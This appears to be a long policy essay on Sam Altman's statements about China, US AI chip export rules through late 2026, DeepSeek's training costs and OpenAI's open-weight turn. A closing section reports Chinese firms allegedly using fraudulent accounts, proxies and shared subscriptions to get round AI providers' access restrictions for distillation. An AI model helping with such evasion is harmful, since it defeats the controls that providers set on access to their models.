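# Sam Altman on China, DeepSeek and AI chip exports

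## AI chips, US export rules and who is speaking

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. He has stated his public position on China mainly in a July 2024 op-ed in The Washington Post, a few posts on X in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. In the op-ed, he argued that a US-led coalition must build AI before authoritarian governments do. All three statements relate to who should have the hardware that AI runs on, and the US government has rewritten its rules on that hardware several times since the op-ed.

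### Why the chips matter and why Washington can withhold them

AI chips, such as those sold by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, are processors built for training and running AI models. Training creates a model by processing vast datasets. Running the model, which engineers call inference, produces answers for users. Both require enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, as Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), and the computing power used for them is called compute. A company without enough chips has to train fewer and smaller models and serve fewer users.

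American leverage comes from the supply chain. US companies design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and US, Japanese and Dutch companies build the machines that chip factories need. China trails in chip quality and, more seriously, in the number of chips it can make. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours tight controls, described the gap to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he cited an estimate that US production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's leading maker. He also cited an estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's total compute through 2025, so the gap in chips used is smaller than the gap in chips made.

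US export controls ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. Congress gave the president this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the rules also apply to a foreign-made item if it contains more than a minimal amount of American content. Other rules cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so such a chip made in Taiwan needs US permission to be shipped to Shanghai.

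### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The present controls date from October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that Nvidia then slowed the link over which its chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the modified chips to Chinese buyers as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In late 2023 BIS blocked these versions too by limiting total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the limits, the H20, which has fewer cores than the H100 but enough memory bandwidth to be well suited to running models.

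Chips and rented compute could still reach Chinese users through third countries. In response, the Biden administration published the diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. In the top tier, the United States and 18 close partners could buy chips without a licence. Countries in the bottom tier, including China, Russia and North Korea, faced a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as an effective ban. Most countries were in the middle tier, which had a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A government could double its cap by agreement with Washington. American companies that wanted to build abroad without a licence for each project had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter outside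 the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numerical parameters set during training. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, this control applied to certain advanced closed-weight models, so it did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

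In April 2025 Donald Trump's second administration began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect stopped the sales. It reversed the decision in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip to China, with the US government taking 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Chinese government then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks it more likely that Chinese officials wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and hold out for something better.

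Between the two H20 decisions, the administration dropped the diffusion rule, announcing the change on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia and Oracle had objected to the rule. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the administration was negotiating to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import large numbers of advanced chips.

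In law, this step was a promise not to enforce the diffusion rule, though people usually call it a rescission. A year later, GAO, the congressional audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the process needed to remove it. The rule had absorbed a November 2023 requirement for a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Feith told the Senate that, with the diffusion rule unenforced, Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore had apparently been able to buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the president had said China could not have. BIS took a different view of the law, issuing guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had stayed in force throughout, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig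 reported.

The largest loosening came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25 per cent payment to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower power. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, that total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that the buyer screens remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Khawam calculated that the volume cap would still let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected output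 of its own factories in 2026.

Approvals soon came close to that number. In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. Approvals are therefore poor evidence of sales. Feith attributed the delay as much to Chinese resistance as to American strictness.

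A Chinese developer can also rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without any chip crossing China's border. An interim rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026, in force three days later, restricts such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text, unusually, to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 570 chips at the top of the performance range that the January rule opened to China, a small cluster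 by the standards of leading AI companies. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The interim rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies operating there. It removes most of the diffusion rule, which Commerce had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

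### Three measures in the defence bill

Congress has meanwhile tried to take some of these decisions from the administration through the annual defence authorisation bill. Legislators add other measures to this bill because they treat it as certain to pass.

The AI Overwatch Act is the most far-reaching of the three measures. It would make Commerce notify Congress at least 30 days before it licenses chips such as the H200 for China and other adversaries, and Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution. This procedure is modelled on the law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block an arms sale this way, none of them successful, because a determined president can veto the resolution. The bill's stronger provisions would ban sales of anything more powerful than the H200, cancel existing licences for the chips it covers, and make it easier for American cloud companies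 to deploy chips in friendly countries.

The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to detect smuggling. The Match Act would press allies, mainly Japan and the Netherlands, to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines. If they refused, the US would use its authority over foreign-made equipment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three measures during 2026, the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The measures became more urgent in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, a suspicion he disputes.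 A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), listed all three in the Senate's package of amendments that might be added to the bill.

The stricter controls were still proposals on 1 December, when Lau and colleagues described a continuing push to get them into the final text of the defence bill. An earlier bill, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025 but was left out of that year's final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The same could happen to the current proposals, and any that are left out will probably have to start again in January, in a Congress that Democrats control.

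### China and third countries

Public argument often merges the question of whether to sell AI chips to China at all with the question of how freely to sell them to other countries, from the Gulf states to Brazil. A person can be strict on either, both or neither. The diffusion rule was strict on both. The Overwatch Act is strict on China and generous to partners. The Trump administration loosened the rules for both China and other countries in 2025, then in November 2026 tightened them for third countries while leaving its H200 policy for China in place.

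As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks argued for selling chips to China because Chinese developers who depend on American chips give Washington leverage, while a ban hands the market to Huawei. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so selling it chips would not remove its wish for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, tried to estimate the ratio of US to Chinese installed compute under different policies. If Washington lets China rent compute through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at seven in 2027 and falls to three or five by 2030. With strict enforcement, including a rollback of the H200 licences, it reaches twelve in 2027 and is anywhere between five and seventeen by 2030. That last range is wide because of uncertainty about China's own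 factories, which American policy on finished chips does not settle.

The debate over selling chips to third countries, unlike the one over selling to China, is about export revenue, diplomatic goodwill, and whether a country that cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones. The two debates overlap because computing power can be diverted. A data centre in Johor can serve a customer in Hangzhou, so a generous policy towards Malaysia is also generous to China unless somebody checks who uses the machines. Anyone who favours open sales to allies and a firm line on Beijing, as Altman broadly does, therefore needs to explain how those checks would work.

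### Altman's words, OpenAI's filings and press reports

Altman's own words are one kind of evidence about where he and OpenAI stand, and they show what he was willing to defend in public. An op-ed is a prepared argument, while a post on X may be a quick reaction to the news. An answer to a senator is unscripted, though a knowingly false one can be a crime. The audience matters too. CSET noted that Altman used the phrase "democratic AI" in a May 2025 letter to staff, but that letter was about OpenAI's corporate structure, not chips for China.

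OpenAI's filings, such as the proposals it sent to the White House in March 2025, tend to be more specific than anything Altman says aloud, and they are a better guide to what the company wants the government to do. But they are the company's requests and can't establish what Altman personally believes. If he doesn't mention a point that a filing makes, that doesn't mean he has backed away from it.

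Press reports of lobbying can reveal what people ask for in private, which the other two kinds of source will not, but they are only as reliable as their own sources. Reuters described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of two of the chip bills based on the account of one former congressional staff member. When about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the Overwatch Act within two days in strikingly similar words, the publication that documented the pattern could not say who had paid for the attacks, if anyone had.

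Commercial interests complicate all three. Chipmakers earn money from sales to China, whereas AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. A hard line on China therefore does little harm to OpenAI's business, so when Altman takes one, it is only weak evidence that he believes in it, though it doesn't suggest he is insincere. OpenAI has a reason to favour looser rules for third countries, because it wants to build data centres abroad. Timing also matters, because Altman wrote the op-ed before the diffusion rule existed, posted about R1 within two weeks of its publication, and testified to the Senate five days before Commerce abandoned the rule.

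## "Democratic" and "authoritarian" AI in the 2024 op-ed

A year before the op-ed, Altman spoke of China mainly as a partner in research. On 10 June 2023 he addressed a Beijing conference by video link, at the invitation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research body. He told the audience that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). His reason was partly technical: in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, Zheng quotes him as saying that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is hard enough to need the best minds from everywhere, and that China has some of the best AI talent in the world. TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* reports that he hoped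 Chinese researchers would make great contributions.

In that speech, Altman described the technology itself as a threat to everyone. Thirteen months later, he attributed the danger to whoever controls it.

### The argument and its premises

The Washington Post published the op-ed on 25 July 2024. Altman, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI will bring great power. Altman believes it is as momentous as electricity or the internet, and he cites Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world.
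2. The US lead is not secure. Authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up, and China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.
3. Authoritarian governments would use AI to cement and expand their power. They would keep its benefits to themselves, make American and other companies share user data, spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons.
4. There is no third option. Either the United States and its allies lead and spread the benefits, or authoritarian governments lead.
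5. Therefore a US-led coalition of like-minded countries must lead.

Few of Altman's critics dispute that AI will bring power, and his warning about the American lead has aged well. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, reached the level of the best American ones, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But its developer let anyone download it, which is hard to square with the prediction that authoritarian countries would hoard the benefits. (A Chinese company made that choice, and Beijing could presumably forbid the next such release.)

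The third premise also mixes harms that depend on who leads in AI with harms that don't. A government with better cyberweapons than its rivals can threaten them, so the lead matters there. But a government needs only adequate AI to spy on its own citizens, even if other countries are ahead, so keeping America in the lead would do little for those citizens. Altman also does not explain how a lead in AI would let a government force foreign companies to hand over user data.

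### Four proposals

Altman first proposes that American AI companies protect their data centres well enough to stop hackers from stealing model weights or training data, and that the government work with them to develop the defences. The main duty here falls on the companies, which have good commercial reasons to accept it. Ma (2024) noted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* that a few weeks before the op-ed, OpenAI had announced a seat on its board's safety and security committee for Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

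Altman wants the government to do much more on infrastructure. He says policymakers should work with companies to build "significantly larger quantities" of data centres and power plants, and that the country should invest in training researchers and engineers. As a precedent, he cites early investment in fibre-optic and coaxial cable, which he says kept the United States at the centre of the digital economy for decades. Companies would help build the infrastructure and gain computing power from it. He does not say how the government and companies would divide the cost.

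The third proposal, which he calls commercial diplomacy, is the one that concerns chips. Altman asks the government to clarify how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries build data centres. It would have to decide which chips, training data and code those data centres may hold, and which are so sensitive that they must stay in the United States. He also wants developers in coalition countries to have ready access to open-source models, but doesn't ask any particular company to supply them. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described the passage as a call for additional export controls. Altman asked for "clarity", which could come from looser rules as well as tighter ones. The diffusion rule, issued less than six months later, was clear.

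Finally, Altman wants new institutions to set norms for AI, with a role for poorer countries. He offers three models. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Another would link the AI safety institutes of countries such as Japan and Britain, and add a fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they commit to "democratic AI protocols". The third is ICANN, now an independent non-profit, which the US government set up in 1998 to standardise internet addresses. Altman leaves this work to governments and asks nothing specific of companies. He adds that governments will need to engage with China and keep up a dialogue.

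On the day of publication, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety laws, welcomed the op-ed's passages on cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety part "vaporware", meaning software that a company announces and never delivers. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), he objected that Altman sought no immediate regulation, only an international body at some distant date and investments that would benefit his business. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted Washington to treat AI companies as national champions, a status that every emerging tech sector seeks.

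The best answer to Green-Lowe is that protecting model weights is itself a safety measure, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards, and that Congress cannot create international rules alone. This explains why Altman looked to international institutions, but not why he proposed no domestic rule. Green-Lowe was right about that omission, since none of the four proposals would require a company to test a model before releasing it.

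### What "democratic" describes

Altman uses "democratic" in three senses in the op-ed. Sometimes it describes where the developer is based, as when he writes that democratic AI is ahead because the American political system has left companies and academics free to innovate. Sometimes it describes the countries that join, which must be like-minded or accept the protocols. When he writes of exporting the values the technology upholds, it seems to describe how people use AI and what it will do for them. An American company serving customers in Canada fits all three senses, but the United Arab Emirates does not fit them all.

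In May 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an Emirati AI company, and four other partners, including Nvidia and Oracle. It was the first Stargate site outside the United States and the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for foreign governments. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". Sherwood News pointed out that the UAE is a monarchy with a history of human rights violations.

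MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI's "Stargate UAE" Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* (2025) cited Freedom House and Human Rights Watch on arbitrary detention, the repression of dissent and the lack of independent media in the UAE. It also cited analysts who expect the UAE government to use its AI investments for surveillance. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* asked whether ChatGPT, if adapted to local wishes, would discuss political dissent or the rights of women and minorities as freely in one country as in another, and found no clear boundary in OpenAI's documents.

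OpenAI's executives defended the project on other grounds. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that such projects help countries determine their own future in AI when most cannot afford to build competitors, according to Fortune (2025). "Infrastructure is destiny," he said, repeating a phrase from Altman's op-ed. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, told Axios that the world will have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that OpenAI has a chance to get much of the world building on democratic AI, as quoted by Tech Policy Press.

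When Sacks said he was perplexed by criticism of the administration's Gulf chip deals, Altman replied on X that the deals were "extremely smart" and that he was sorry "naive people" were giving Sacks grief. TechSpot's *Sam Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia* contrasts this with the concern of Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, that the chips might reach the Chinese Communist Party. Neither Schumer's concern nor Altman's reply was about Emirati dissidents.

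There is a better case for the project than the one Altman made. The UAE has the money to build data centres with some partner, and if that partner is American, Washington keeps some say over the chips and who rents them. This is a respectable argument about alliances, but its weakness is that it would work just as well if Altman replaced "democratic" with "American-aligned". His third premise, that authoritarian governments use AI to cement their power, applies to Abu Dhabi too, unless it holds only for America's rivals. In that case, the contest is between blocs of states, and the democratic bloc includes some states that are not democracies.

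There are signs that Altman always had the narrower meaning in mind. The only authoritarian states he names in the op-ed are Russia and China. In February 2024, five months before the op-ed appeared, he told the UAE's AI minister that the country could serve as the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI and later lead on global rules (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*).

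### Whether there is a third option

The claim that there is no third option leaves out several possible futures. The United States and China could stay roughly level, with neither able to dictate to the other. They could agree on common rules. A few companies could end up with more control than any government, an outcome Altman was worrying about by 2026, according to TechRadar. Or everyone could decline to build the most dangerous systems.

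Altman had partly allowed for an agreement, since his fourth proposal includes dialogue with China. A charitable reading of his argument is that somebody will have the largest say in the rules, and that democracies will negotiate better if they are ahead. This is plausible, but it is weaker than the claim he made, because democracies could benefit from a lead without everything depending on it.

Describing AI as a race may also make agreement harder to reach. Chen (2026) made this objection in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, arguing that declaring a winner would not remove the shared risks. Two days later, in the same newspaper, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts saw American calls to slow down, including Altman's,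 as a way to contain China. A state newspaper might have published that view regardless of what Altman wrote in 2024, and four years of export controls have surely done more to antagonize Beijing than one op-ed.

The stronger evidence for the objection comes from Washington. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because it would make the country lose its edge. Both men used the op-ed's reasoning against a policy that Altman supported by then.

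In Altman's defence, he kept asking for talks, and wanting to win the race is compatible with wanting rules for it. That month he suggested in an interview that Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize by agreeing on "some shared standards and testing", Fortune reported (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). The News International's *Altman* (2026) described his idea as closer to a shared checklist than a sweeping treaty. Ten days later, an OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about cooperation (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). However, neither government took up the idea of a slowdown. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and that a Chinese foreign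 ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering".

### The November 2026 proposal

In July 2026, *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) still described the choice between democracies and authoritarian governments as central to Altman's position. Within days, Altman was also discussing a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to escape human control. He told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. Axios reported that he had discussed such tools with the White House. It also reported that he wanted government, not any one company, to make the decision through democratic processes, which is another sense of "democratic" and perhaps the most ordinary one.

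On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, proposing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They accept that competition will continue and that countries have security and economic interests in advanced AI, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

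They suggest perplexity as a metric. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and misses what models gain by reasoning step by step. Faisal (2026) observed in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because the company computed them on its own internal code.

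Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Faisal adds that they give government no role, which is odd given what Altman had said in the summer and his call at the UN Security Council in September for countries to adopt shared standards. Green-Lowe's 2024 complaint therefore still has some force, though less than before, because OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, putting it at a real disadvantage to competitors.

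Gao Wen, who directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese government on AI, was unpersuaded. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should aim at making systems trustworthy. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) presents this as an answer to calls for a slowdown from Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rather than to the details of the proposal made two days earlier. Gao's position is not wholly opposed to that proposal, since a monitoring test is a test of trustworthiness, but he rejects holding back capability.

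Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in October that Chinese developers feel the risks less than American ones do because Chinese models are weaker, according to *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He said their priority is to catch up, and that once they have, they will judge the risks as the American companies do.

Taken literally, "no third option" is inconsistent with Altman's current position. He now says he would prefer that nobody build superintelligence than that humans lose control, and in that case neither democracies nor authoritarian governments would lead the world with it. The danger has also changed. In 2024 it was that the wrong government would hold AI, which an American lead could at least address, but an American lead would not make a system that nobody can control any safer.

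The two positions are compatible if the United States leads up to a limit that everyone, including Chinese companies, observes. If Chinese companies refuse, the 2024 reasoning implies that OpenAI should continue, because stopping would give the lead to an authoritarian state, but the 2026 commitment would require it to stop. Altman has not said which would take precedence. If Xu is right about his own industry, Chinese developers will become more willing to accept limits as the American lead shrinks, but Altman wrote the op-ed to prevent that lead from shrinking.

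## DeepSeek, cheap models and the need for compute

Six months after the op-ed, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek seemed to have nearly closed that lead on a small budget. The company is based in Hangzhou and grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund. In late December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) rated R1 as comparable to OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Anyone may download and modify R1 under a permissive licence, but DeepSeek did not release the training data.

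DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 on problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever reasoning led to correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method alone raised the score of an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on an American mathematics competition. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training.

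By the last weekend of January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. On Monday 27 January share prices fell around the world. The Standard explained that investors had assumed better AI needs ever more computing power. A good model that reportedly cost $5.6 million to train seemed to contradict that assumption. SoftBank had announced Stargate, a $500 billion US data centre project, with OpenAI and Oracle on 21 January. Its shares fell another 4.7 per cent on Tuesday morning.

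### Altman's posts of 27 January

Altman responded on X that night. According to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*, he praised R1, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", without endorsing any figure for what DeepSeek had spent. He wrote that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and that a new competitor was "legit invigorating". He promised to bring some releases forward and wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before to succeed at our mission".

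The boast about better models was reasonable. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told reporters that R1 was where OpenAI had been some months earlier. Raschka (2026) later calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came out 130 days after a proprietary model first reached its score. But by Friday Altman was more cautious, telling Reddit users that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years.

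Altman's claim about compute addressed the fear behind the sell-off, and he had an obvious commercial reason to make it because Stargate had just been announced. The claim is narrower than it sounds. It is about OpenAI's mission, which concerns artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that works at human level in many fields), so a cheap and capable chatbot does not refute it. Knowing what DeepSeek spent its money on helps in judging the claim.

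### What the $5.6 million covers

The figure comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and describes V3, not R1. DeepSeek counted 2,664,000 hours of H800 chip time for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for final tuning. It then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, the main run would take about 54 days.

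The company disclosed that the sum left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also omits salaries and the cost of the cluster when the chips are doing other work. Renting 2,048 chips for a full year at the same price would cost about $36 million. The further training that produced R1 cost much less, at $294,000 for 147,000 chip hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The reported number of chip hours for training V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million for a model like V3, which is close to the reported number. Much of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, took 2.1 million hours on the H100,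 a similar chip. The error was to compare the cost of one successful run with American companies' whole budgets for research, training and serving users.

### Why efficiency need not erase a lead

In May, Altman gave the Senate a more careful version of his argument in his written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025). He stated that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. As evidence, he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is much faster than tenfold a year.

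Suppose that capability equals the base-ten logarithm of compute multiplied by efficiency. Company A has 100 units of compute, company B has 10, and both start with an efficiency of 1.

| | Company A | Company B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both become ten times as efficient | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Only B becomes ten times as efficient | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When both companies improve, B reaches A's old level on a tenth of the compute, but A advances by the same amount, so B seems to have caught up only if you ignore A's progress. Altman had this situation in mind, and it fits R1 fairly well because DeepSeek published so much of its method. The gap closes if B keeps its improvement secret, or if B gains by copying A's results, which A cannot do in return.

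A's advantage can also lose its value while the gap stays the same. If most customers need only level 2, both companies can serve them after the shared improvement, and A earns very little from its extra 90 units. The logarithm makes this worse, because each further level takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Altman answers in the testimony that the social and economic value of intelligence rises "super-exponentially" as intelligence increases. He gives this as OpenAI's belief and offers no evidence, though the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars depends heavily on it.

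Running the models is a separate source of demand for compute. If each answer takes a tenth of the compute, total demand rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Reasoning models like R1 also write hundreds or thousands of extra tokens before they answer, which supports Altman's argument. So he was probably right that R1 gave OpenAI no reason to want fewer chips, though it is more doubtful that those chips would keep OpenAI far ahead.

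### The turn to open weights

DeepSeek changed Altman's mind, or at least his public position, about giving models away. In the same Reddit session, on 31 January, he wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), he also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

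By May, Altman was giving a strategic reason for releasing an open model. Senator Ted Budd feared that developers in poorer countries would build on Chinese open models, and Altman promised a leading open model that summer "because we want people to build on the US stack", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. By "stack" he meant everything from chips to applications. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. That month, Altman told CNBC that without it the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a factor in the decision, though not the only one.

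OpenAI kept selling access to its strongest models without releasing their weights, which fits the strategic reason better than the remark about history. The strategy has not yet worked as Altman hoped. In December 2026, Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model, about three months behind the best Chinese one.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. But when reporters in Tokyo asked Altman on 3 February whether he would sue, he said OpenAI had no plans to do so "right now" and would concentrate on its products.

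In its reply, in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such text on purpose. This limited claim is plausible, because ChatGPT's answers were widespread on the web by 2024.

OpenAI made its accusation more specific in February 2026, when it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs. Just Security reports that Anthropic, another American developer, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly China-based groups of industrial-scale campaigns that he said let foreign developers appear to match American models at a fraction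 of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would frighten anyone in China.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek of running organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. The three US agencies consider distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, and believe the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

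China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry answered only part of the charge, because the agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself and object to the proxies and shared subscriptions that Chinese companies used to get round restrictions. The complaint of a double standard is stronger against OpenAI, which trained its own models on other people's writing and which The New York Times sued for doing so.

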